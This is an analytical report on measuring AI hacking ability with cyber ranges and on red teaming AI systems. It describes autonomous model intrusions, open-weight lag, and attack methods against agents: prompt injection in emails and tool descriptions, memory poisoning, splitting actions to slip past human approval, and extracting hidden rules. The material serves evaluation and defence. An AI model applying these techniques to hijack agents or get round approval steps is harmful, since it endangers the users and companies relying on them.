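AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that both models solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The exact counts, times and costs come from press accounts of AISI's results, and those accounts agree. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early.

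The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Headlines reported this run, but the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker could start twelve copies at once and stop when the first one succeeded, but would have to pay for all twelve until then. Some coverage also compared the five hours with AISI's five months, but Thesis9 points out that AISI spent those months building the test.

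Zorz quotes AISI's technical report, which describes how the models got through by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them and building or repairing their own tools. This suggests that the models were not just running through a list of known techniques, an approach that a planted route might reward. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges.

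The jump from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to a perfect record with the Astra models probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because scoring a long chain of steps as a single pass or fail magnifies small gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured a smaller but still large improvement on CyScenarioBench, from an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Progress over a longer period is harder to attribute to scoring. In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reported that current models all scored 0% on the company's own five ranges without hints.

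### What ten or twelve runs can support

A range run is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually do about ten. The table shows the number of complete attacks and the underlying success rates compatible with each number. The Doing Life counts come from Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Compatible success rates (95%) |
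|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
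| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | at least 76% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | at least 78% |

These are exact binomial intervals. A model with a true success rate of 26% would score 6 or more out of 10 only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 88% would score 6 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For a perfect record, only the lower limit matters. A model with success rate p completes all twelve runs with probability p¹², and setting p¹² to 0.05 gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%.

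Comparisons between models are even less certain. The newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones nine times between them. If the two were equally good, chance alone would still give one or the other at least six of those nine successes about 37% of the time. AISI first counted 2 successes in 10 runs for GPT-5.5, against 3 in 10 for the first version of Mythos Preview. Ten runs per model were too few to show whether OpenAI had nearly caught up, though Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took the counts as a sign that it had.

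The research group Epoch AI judged that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that the April version was much better at developing exploits. Some of the disagreement arose because people were using the same name for different versions.

Even the low end of an interval can be alarming for a defender. At a success rate of 26%, an attacker who makes four independent attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that failed attempts don't set the attacker back or alert anyone.

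The intervals also don't account for variation between networks. Twelve runs on Zero Energy measure how consistently GPT-6.2 Astra beats that network, but they provide a sample of only one for estimating what share of hardened company networks it could beat. Even if AISI had picked the network at random, one success in one trial would support a lower limit of only 5% on that share. AISI left its ranges out of its time horizon calculation because it had only two when it published the results.

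### How the token budget changes the result

AISI stopped each run on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview's average progress was still rising at that point, so some of its failed runs might have succeeded with more tokens. Similarly, AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have completed Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Unless the model had used fewer tokens under a limit, a cap of 70 million would have cut off at least six of the twelve runs and lowered the published result to 6 of 12 at best, even though the model's ability was the same.

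Long runs also depend on what information the model retains. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, whenever a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the test software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. This would happen many times in a run of 73 million tokens, and the model may lose a password or a record of a failed idea if a summary omits it.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that had the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped most with questions that a model answers without using a computer, and least on tasks where the computer keeps its state between commands, as it does on a range. So an attacker with a fixed budget would probably do better with one long run than with ten short ones.

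### How much the caveats matter

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and vets anyone who wants broader access. An attacker would have to keep getting around those safeguards for hours while OpenAI monitored how the model was being used.

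The range's misconfigured router changed what kind of attack the test represents. AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network and compromise an exposed machine first, but the fault let them reach protected internal services directly. Although the models had no credentials, AISI treats the runs as if they had started after an initial break-in, according to Thesis9.

The result is therefore good evidence about what could happen after an employee opens a malicious attachment, but weak evidence about breaking into a hardened company from the internet. The fault also has little effect on the comparison with April, because The Last Ones and Cooling Tower give the model initial access by design. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

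Other conditions also made the range easier to attack than a well-run network. Its Windows machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in memory, was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation. This could matter in a test whose goal was a login secret, but only if the models took secrets from memory.

The range is also small, with no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. A real network gives an attacker more to search through but also more mistakes to find, so its size could make an attack harder or easier overall. AISI regards the results as a lower bound, since better tools, a bigger budget or a skilled human guiding the model could improve on them.

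### Tests with active defenders

The most important limitation is that no security team, human or AI, investigated alerts, cut off machines or changed passwords, although Zero Energy's endpoint protection could block or flag an action automatically. AISI had warned in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and the Zero Energy result leaves that question open for the Astra models.

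An invented example shows how much defenders could change a result. Suppose a model can complete every step of a 32-step attack, so it scores 100% on an undefended range. If each step had a 3% chance of raising an alert that the security team acts on, the model would finish unnoticed about 38% of the time (0.97³²). At 10% per step, that falls to about 3%.

Some evidence suggests that AI attackers are easy to notice. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that agents could alter their attack code to get past defences on individual machines, but left warning signals and varied a lot from run to run. Both findings predate the Astra models, and agents have no reason to be quiet unless they are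 penalised for noise.

Warning signals help only if somebody acts on them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent human red teams against two critical infrastructure organisations and gained control of the whole Windows domain in both. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. An undefended range may be a fair model of a network like the other organisation's. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run could also finish before a team that works office hours had read many of the night's alerts, since a run that began at six in the evening would end at about half past nine the next morning.

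A test with active defenders would measure how long an intrusion goes unnoticed, how far the model gets in that time and whether it can regain access after the defenders remove it. It would also show whether the model needs more time and tokens when it tries to avoid detection. Such tests are harder to standardise because the score depends on the defenders as well as the attacker. Human defenders get tired and learn from each run, and AI defenders go out of date as quickly as AI attackers.

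RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. RAND also saw one AI model save time and money by building on what a different model had done to the same system. A defended range could test for this by starting after an incomplete clean-up of an earlier attack. Researchers have published small experiments that set AI attackers against AI defenders. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but none of the range results described here comes from a test with a team responding to the attack.

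### How far open-weight models lag behind

AISI uses the same tests to estimate how long a new hacking ability stays confined to closed models, whose developers control access. It takes a leading open-weight model, finds the closed frontier model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months.

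The newer range is the spread between different tests and models, not a margin of error. On single tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on single tasks. On The Last Ones, it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier of hacking skill even then, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was longer than the headline figure.

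AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on few networks. AISI also can't tell from it why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stopped making progress, perhaps because it lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

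In July, Kimi K3 performed far below the frontier on The Last Ones, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that distance. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) uses Doing Life, Doing Life Advanced and Zero Energy to compare it with Anthropic's model, which came out in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore released four months after Claude Mythos 5, and anyone could download it after five. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the ability available to everyone has risen.

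These samples are too small to show how "comparable" the two models are. On Doing Life, one completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 2 of 10, so either could be twice as reliable as the other. Kimi K3.1 Pro also completed Doing Life Advanced once, and neither model solved Zero Energy.

The cost of these attacks will not deter many attackers. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts on Doing Life would spend about $140 per success.

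Defenders treat the lag as advance notice because released weights can't be recalled. The developer of a closed model can improve its filters, ban users or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded it. Users can also train away an open-weight model's refusals, though AISI didn't need to, since Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. While an ability exists only in closed models, defenders with access to those models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent model without safeguards.

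GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models trail it by 4 to 7 months, one able to solve Zero Energy would appear between early January and early April 2027. This range is simple arithmetic rather than an AISI forecast, and AISI cautioned in July that the past lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps. A company with a hardened network could still use the earlier date as the deadline for having its monitoring and recovery plans ready.

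## Red teaming by human experts

A cyber range shows what a model can do for an attacker. Red teamers attack a company's email assistant to find out whether an attacker could turn it against the company.

The term red teaming comes from war games. Prussian officers in the early nineteenth century used blue pieces for their own army and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. AI red teams imitate ordinary users as well as opponents.

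### An operation step by step

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's work and the headings it uses to record each attack. The table applies these headings to the paper's example, an assistant that summarises emails, and to an invented failure with no attacker.

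| Heading | A scammer attacks | A user runs into a failure |
|---|---|---|
| System | The email assistant | The email assistant |
| Actor | A scammer who can send the user an email | A busy employee with no bad intent |
| Tactics and techniques | A prompt injection hidden in the email | An ordinary request to summarise a long thread |
| Weakness | The model does not reliably separate instructions from data | The model leaves out details without warning |
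| Impact | The user clicks a malicious link in the summary and loses data or installs malware | The company misses a payment deadline |

In a well-run operation, the red team and the system's owner first agree on rules of engagement: which systems the team may touch, where it must stop and who will receive the findings. The team then chooses a harm to look for, such as an outsider obtaining the company's contracts through the email assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to how it could happen. A team that starts from a favourite technique may find flaws that hurt nobody.

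Next the team lists what the assistant reads, which tools it can use, which actions need a person's approval and what conventional software surrounds the model. The team also considers the model's abilities. If a small model cannot read text in an unusual encoding, attacks that rely on that encoding waste the team's time.

The actor a red team imitates limits what the team may know and do. An outsider can send the assistant an email but cannot log in and question it, as a disgruntled employee could. If testers imitating an outsider use an employee's access, they will report attacks that no outsider could carry out.

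During the attack, the testers usually start with methods that take little effort, vary them when they fail and log each attempt. For each success, they record the steps to reproduce it, the weakness it exploited and its impact. Recording weakness and impact separately helps because they often have different remedies. For example, the company cannot fully prevent the model from following hidden instructions, but it can stop the assistant from opening the contracts folder.

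The team gives its record to whoever can act on it, who may be the model's developer, the engineers who built the assistant or the administrator who set its permissions. The testers then attack again to see whether the fix works and has caused any new problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these repeated rounds break-fix cycles.

Retesting an AI system takes more attempts than retesting most software, because the same input can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Suppose a prompt injection worked 5% of the time before a fix. If the fix did nothing, 20 new attempts would still all fail about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Testers would need 59 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%, and even then a reworded injection might succeed.

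### MITRE ATLAS

Microsoft defines a tactic as a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and a technique as a method for completing that stage, such as a jailbreak. Where possible, its red team matches tactics and techniques to two public catalogues maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations published the first version of ATLAS in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE renamed it ATLAS in 2021.

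ATLAS is a grid with a column for each tactic and the known techniques listed underneath. It also has case studies of real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. Two teams that file an attack under the same entry can compare findings even if they use different names for it, and a team can check the columns for stages it has never tested. The entries don't show how often attackers use a technique or how often it works. ATLAS also concerns adversaries, so the case of the employee who misses a deadline doesn't fit naturally in it.

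### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Some products were standalone models, and others were assistants, plugins and apps that contained a model.

Much academic research on attacking AI uses a model's internal parameters to calculate how to alter an input. This requires a lot of computation and usually full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simpler methods often work just as well. In one operation, a model that accepted both images and text refused harmful requests that the testers typed, but complied when they put the instructions inside an image.

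The weak point may also be outside the model. In a video-processing app, the team found an outdated version of a common media component. An attacker could use a crafted file to make the app's server send requests to the internal network, which outsiders should not be able to reach. This type of flaw predates language models, and testers who only sent prompts to the model would have missed it.

Other operations depended on human judgement. Testers who examine how a chatbot responds to a user in distress must decide what a good response would be. Testing in specialised subjects or other languages requires people who know them. The team automates part of its work with PyRIT, its own open-source tool, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider people essential for these judgements.

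Microsoft's red team also insists that red teaming is not benchmarking. A benchmark is easy to repeat and allows comparisons, but it can only cover harms that someone has already defined. When newer models became more persuasive, the team wanted to know whether a scammer could use one to deceive people automatically. The testers had no ready-made test for this harm, so they explored it by building a prototype that connected a language model to speech software.

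Red teaming is much better at finding failures than at measuring them. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. If a team reports twelve flaws in one product and four in another, it may have spent three times as long on the first. Red teaming and benchmarking work best together, with red teamers finding a new kind of failure and benchmark designers then measuring it across many models.

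### The 2026 revision for agents

In April 2025, Microsoft published a taxonomy of the ways AI agents fail, based largely on interviews, threat modelling and its early experience. Microsoft revised it in June 2026, partly because its red team had by then spent a year attacking deployed agents, according to its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*.

The other three reasons were changes in the technology. Open-source software for building agents spread before security teams were ready. OpenClaw, released in January 2026, attracted more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, and an audit soon after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and hiding instructions in a tool's description went from a theoretical attack to a practical one. Finally, agents that operate a computer through its screen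 moved from research into products.

Microsoft added seven categories:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from outside contains written instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent does not check |
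| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen that looks harmless to people carries instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | Material that an attacker plants early in a long session skews the agent's later steps |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious tool server exploits the connection standard, for instance by overriding a trusted server |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, hidden instructions or approval rules |

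The categories overlap. A tool with hidden instructions in its description could count as either supply chain compromise or MCP abuse, so the list works better as a reminder of what to test than as a basis for statistics.

Bypassing human approval, an obvious safeguard for the email assistant's messages, was the attack that worked most consistently in Microsoft's engagements. The testers exploited users' fatigue with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. They also manipulated systems that did not automatically ask for approval. In several engagements, a single external input led to serious results, such as stolen data, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent.

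Prompt injection through outside material remained the most reliable way to attack the agent. The testers often combined it with an attack on the agent's long-term memory, where one successful injection could plant an instruction that affected later sessions. Many of the most damaging attacks also relied on details of the agent's tools or rules, which the testers could often get by asking the agent.

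Microsoft reports these frequencies in words such as "very high", without counts. A company can use them to decide what to test first, but not to estimate how likely its own agent is to fail.

The findings suggest how to improve an approval step. Microsoft recommends that fixed rules determine when the agent must ask for approval, with stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The request should describe the commands the agent is about to run rather than repeat the agent's account of them. For example, the email assistant could show the actual recipient and attachment before it sends a message.

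### How red teamers choose targets and judge success

Microsoft's account comes from a large company describing its own work. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The study also left out work on security exploits, so it mostly shows how researchers look for harmful text.

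Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for many different ones that worked. The other two treated it as detection, deciding in advance what counted as harmful, such as hate speech, and looking for that.

Ten participants reused existing datasets, which usually meant adopting someone else's definition of harm, but they still made some choices themselves. One concentrated on requests for illegal advice because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings of the same ones, so a model that refuses them all has passed far fewer distinct tests than there are entries in the dataset.

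Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single questions and answers. Testing longer conversations can reveal more, because a user who hides their purpose over several turns may get an answer the model would refuse if asked directly. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one pointed out that it takes a professional to judge instructions for making a poison gas.

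Participants often found it hard to say whether an attack had succeeded. A model might refuse and then answer anyway, or give useless instructions in response to a dangerous question. Two teams could report different results from the same conversations if one counts any engagement with the request as a success and the other counts only answers that could help someone do harm.

The volume of material also makes red teaming harder. One participant ran a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Many participants used language models as judges, and eight included some human checking. Another participant's lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its tests broke the company's terms of use, a problem that a developer's own red team would not have.

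### How findings get acted on

Companies may not fix a problem even when red teamers identify it clearly. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work in companies, universities and government projects. Eleven said red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage can require an expensive redesign and delay the launch.

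In one project, the testers got into the back end of an AI weather system and paused the sensors that fed it. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture. Managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop. On another project, a tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Red teams were also often small and junior. On one project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

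Some organisations tested only what regulators would check. One participant received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said the company's policy was to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because it expected regulators to target the least compliant company.

Working closely with developers can also narrow testers' search for flaws. One participant said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look where the developers expect flaws. Outsiders avoid this, but they may lack the access needed to find deeper flaws.

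Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. Still, teams outside China also have deadlines and junior staff. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, when changes are easier to make and the testers are less likely to seem like a threat to the launch.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

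Most red teaming happens in private, but in August 2023 leading AI companies let the public attack their models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In a White House account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind. Over two and a half days, participants exchanged 164,208 messages with eight models in 17,469 conversations, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*.

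The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges, from getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number to making it invent a law. The 2,244 participants submitted 6,384 conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which does not match those counts.)

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports success rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. These figures mainly show how often the graders agreed with the participants, not how often the chatbots failed, because participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had won. Somebody who tried twenty sums and submitted the one wrong answer would count as one success out of one.

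Participants also divided their attention unevenly. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, but only 191 went to a challenge about overcorrection, where a model answers similar questions inconsistently because it overcompensates to protect a minority group. A short list of overcorrection failures could mean only that few people looked for them.

ITPro Today found the chatbots rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies, while CyberScoop saw wide gaps in their safety systems. The event could not settle this disagreement. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) notes that some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete services with extra filters, and that the published conversations did not identify whose model was being tested.

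The most successful strategies, such as asking for a story, suggesting a role or speaking with authority on a subject, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. A model might therefore confirm a mistaken belief for someone who states it confidently, even if they aren't trying to trick it. This supports Microsoft's practice of imitating harmless users as well as attackers.

The 2024 exercise at DEF CON was harder. Participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, which describes what a model is meant to do, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) described the event as less flashy and more procedural. Testing against a model card gives participants a specific claim to disprove, so a single odd answer is no longer enough.

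### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including DEF CON and the testing of GPT-4. They argued that some uses of red teaming come close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They accepted that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but objected to presenting it as an answer to every risk.

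Some of the red-teaming exercises studied had specific aims, such as finding risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Testers with little time kept returning to subjects where attacks were easy. The organisers published examples of what they had found in only half of the cases, and there was no common standard for reporting.

Vague scope is the easiest of these problems to fix. Microsoft's headings require a team to name the system, the actor and the impact. Feffer and colleagues propose questions that also cover which version of the model the team tested, what resources the team had and how it will judge success. But a precise scope can still be a poor one. The list of banned terms in Ren and colleagues' study was clear, but a chatbot could give dangerous advice without using any of them.

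Reporting remains patchy. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five case studies from more than 80 operations and do not report how many findings led to repairs. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since attackers could use a full report to exploit an unfixed flaw, but it also prevents outsiders from telling a thorough exercise from a superficial one.

The criticism of red teaming is strongest on whether companies have to fix the problems it finds. A 2023 US executive order directed federal agencies to develop guidelines for AI red teaming, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Where no law or contract requires a repair, the company that receives the findings decides what to do with them, and Ren and colleagues' interviews show how that can go wrong. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a performance unless the organisation tracks, ranks and repairs each problem, then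 checks the repair.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, which already has procedures for much of this. Sinha, Feffer and Heidari worked on both this paper and the 2024 critique. The paper points to a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its conventional software. Cyber teams working this way would have missed the prompt injection in Microsoft's products, and AI teams would have missed the outdated media component.

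The proposed rules of engagement would require the owner to protect good-faith testers from legal action and let them publish after a grace period. Testers would have to stay within the agreed limits and report flaws responsibly. The rules would also make clear to both sides who had to warn other affected companies. Without such coordination, one company may fix a flaw that remains in other companies' models. Researchers once told OpenAI about a flaw that allowed training data to be extracted from its models. OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

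Opponents reply that AI differs too much from other software to borrow its procedures. They fear that doing so would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly, and they want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. Their best evidence is that many AI flaws have no known fix. Programmers cannot repair prompt injection with a small change to the code, as they often can with a conventional vulnerability.

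Sinha and colleagues answer that cybersecurity has long dealt with flaws it cannot fully repair, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers block the known exploits and add other layers of defence. This argument is convincing for the email assistant, where permissions and conventional software determine much of the damage. It helps less with a chatbot that gives bad advice to a distressed user, because people must first agree on what counts as bad advice. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity, accept that its practices may not transfer completely.

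Even with better procedures, a red team could not certify that a system is safe. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) compare the problem to software testing. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁴⁰ possible paths, or about 1.1 trillion, and a language model accepts far more inputs than that. Testers can try only a sample, and they cannot know how failures are distributed among the rest. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that red teaming has helped make companies' safety claims acceptable but cannot guarantee them.

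Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim as making attacks take more effort, and they do not claim a guarantee either. Others can at least partly check whether attacks have become harder. A red team could record how many hours its testers needed to achieve the same impact before and after the repairs. A company buying an email assistant could ask its supplier for those figures, the permissions the assistant had during the tests and a list of unresolved findings.

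## Automated red teaming and how attack success is measured

A human red team that spends weeks testing an email assistant may have to start again when the supplier replaces its model. Large companies also release more AI products than their testers can cover, and an agent connected to many services can combine its tools in too many ways to test by hand. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a personal agent with 30 services and 914 tools, which allow about 764 million sequences of three tool calls (914³). Most of these sequences would make no sense because many tools need something that another tool produces. For example, an agent can't share a document that doesn't exist. Jung and colleagues had a model map these dependencies, then worked backwards from harmful outcomes to the sequences of calls that could cause them.

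### The automated loop and PyRIT

In most automated red teaming, an attacking model proposes an input, the target responds, a judge scores the result, and the attacker uses the score to write its next input. The judge can be a fixed rule, a person or another language model. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Suppose a team wants to know whether an outsider can make the email assistant forward a contract. The attacking model's first email contains a blunt instruction, which the assistant ignores, so the judge gives the email a low score. The attacking model then tries to make the request look like ordinary business and keeps any changes that raise the score.

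PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for automated red teaming, has five components. Datasets supply the starting prompts, and a target connects PyRIT to the system under test. An orchestrator carries out the attack strategy, a scoring engine judges the responses, and a memory database stores every exchange. The orchestrator can send a fixed list of prompts or hold a conversation in which it adapts to each refusal. A team can rerun the same tests automatically whenever the model changes.

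The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, found PyRIT useful for long adversarial conversations, scoring and logging. But PyRIT does not natively model an agent's state, its permissions or the tools it runs. If a tester writes a prompt telling the model that it has an administrator's role, the role exists only in the conversation, so the test doesn't involve any real access control.

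PyRIT could therefore show that the model behind the email assistant agrees to forward a contract. To learn whether the contract would leave the company, the team would have to connect PyRIT to the working assistant and check the outgoing mail. The Cloud Security Alliance also found that PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns, so users must build their own datasets.

Some newer tests check the outcome directly. In the benchmark used in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the judge inspects the simulated environment after each attack. An attack does not count as a success if the agent only promises to do something harmful.

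### Human and automated attackers compared

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a site where people practise attacking AI systems. The study covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

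These percentages show how often a participant eventually solved a challenge, however many attempts it took. Single attempts succeeded only 1.97% of the time. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8, so much of automation's advantage may come from trying more often.

Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who had used automation, partly from the number of requests. Their first rules labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of 10 or fewer as manual. A classifier and two language models then sorted the less obvious cases. Someone who stopped after five attempts would normally count as a manual success or a manual failure, depending on whether the fifth attempt worked.

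Participants also chose whether to automate, and used automation in 347 of roughly 6,600 participant-challenge pairs. People who write a script to solve a puzzle are probably more skilled and determined than those who try a few prompts and leave, so they might have done better by hand too. But participants had more reason to automate when a challenge was hard, which would tend to lower automation's success rate.

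Comparing results within a single challenge removes differences in difficulty. Automation was usually still ahead, with 95% against 84% on one popular challenge, but it was behind on another, with 27% against 33%. Many challenges had only a few automated cases. A fairer experiment would randomly assign people to the two approaches and give them equal time. Without that, the study can't show how much automation would help a particular tester, but it is good evidence that persistent automated attackers often get through.

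Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should find promising ideas and let software explore the variations. In their data, participants who mixed manual and automated approaches solved 63.1% of challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. This may be because some people turned to automation only after getting stuck.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested language models working alone on 70 Crucible challenges. Most models had ten runs per challenge, each of up to 100 steps. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges (61%) at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of all its runs. Frontier models had an average success rate of 49% on prompt injection, but even the best stayed below 26% on challenges that involved exploiting the surrounding system. The paper reports that models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. This exaggerates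 the difference if the human times include breaks, as the solving times in the earlier Crucible study do.

More recent models are much stronger attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set Google's models against each other in prompt-injection tests. With up to 150 queries per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash successfully attacked Gemini 3.7 Flash in 30% of scenarios, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 69%. Gemini 4 Argon also scores far higher on ExploitBench, at 87.4% against 22.3%, so skill at writing injections may grow along with other hacking skills.

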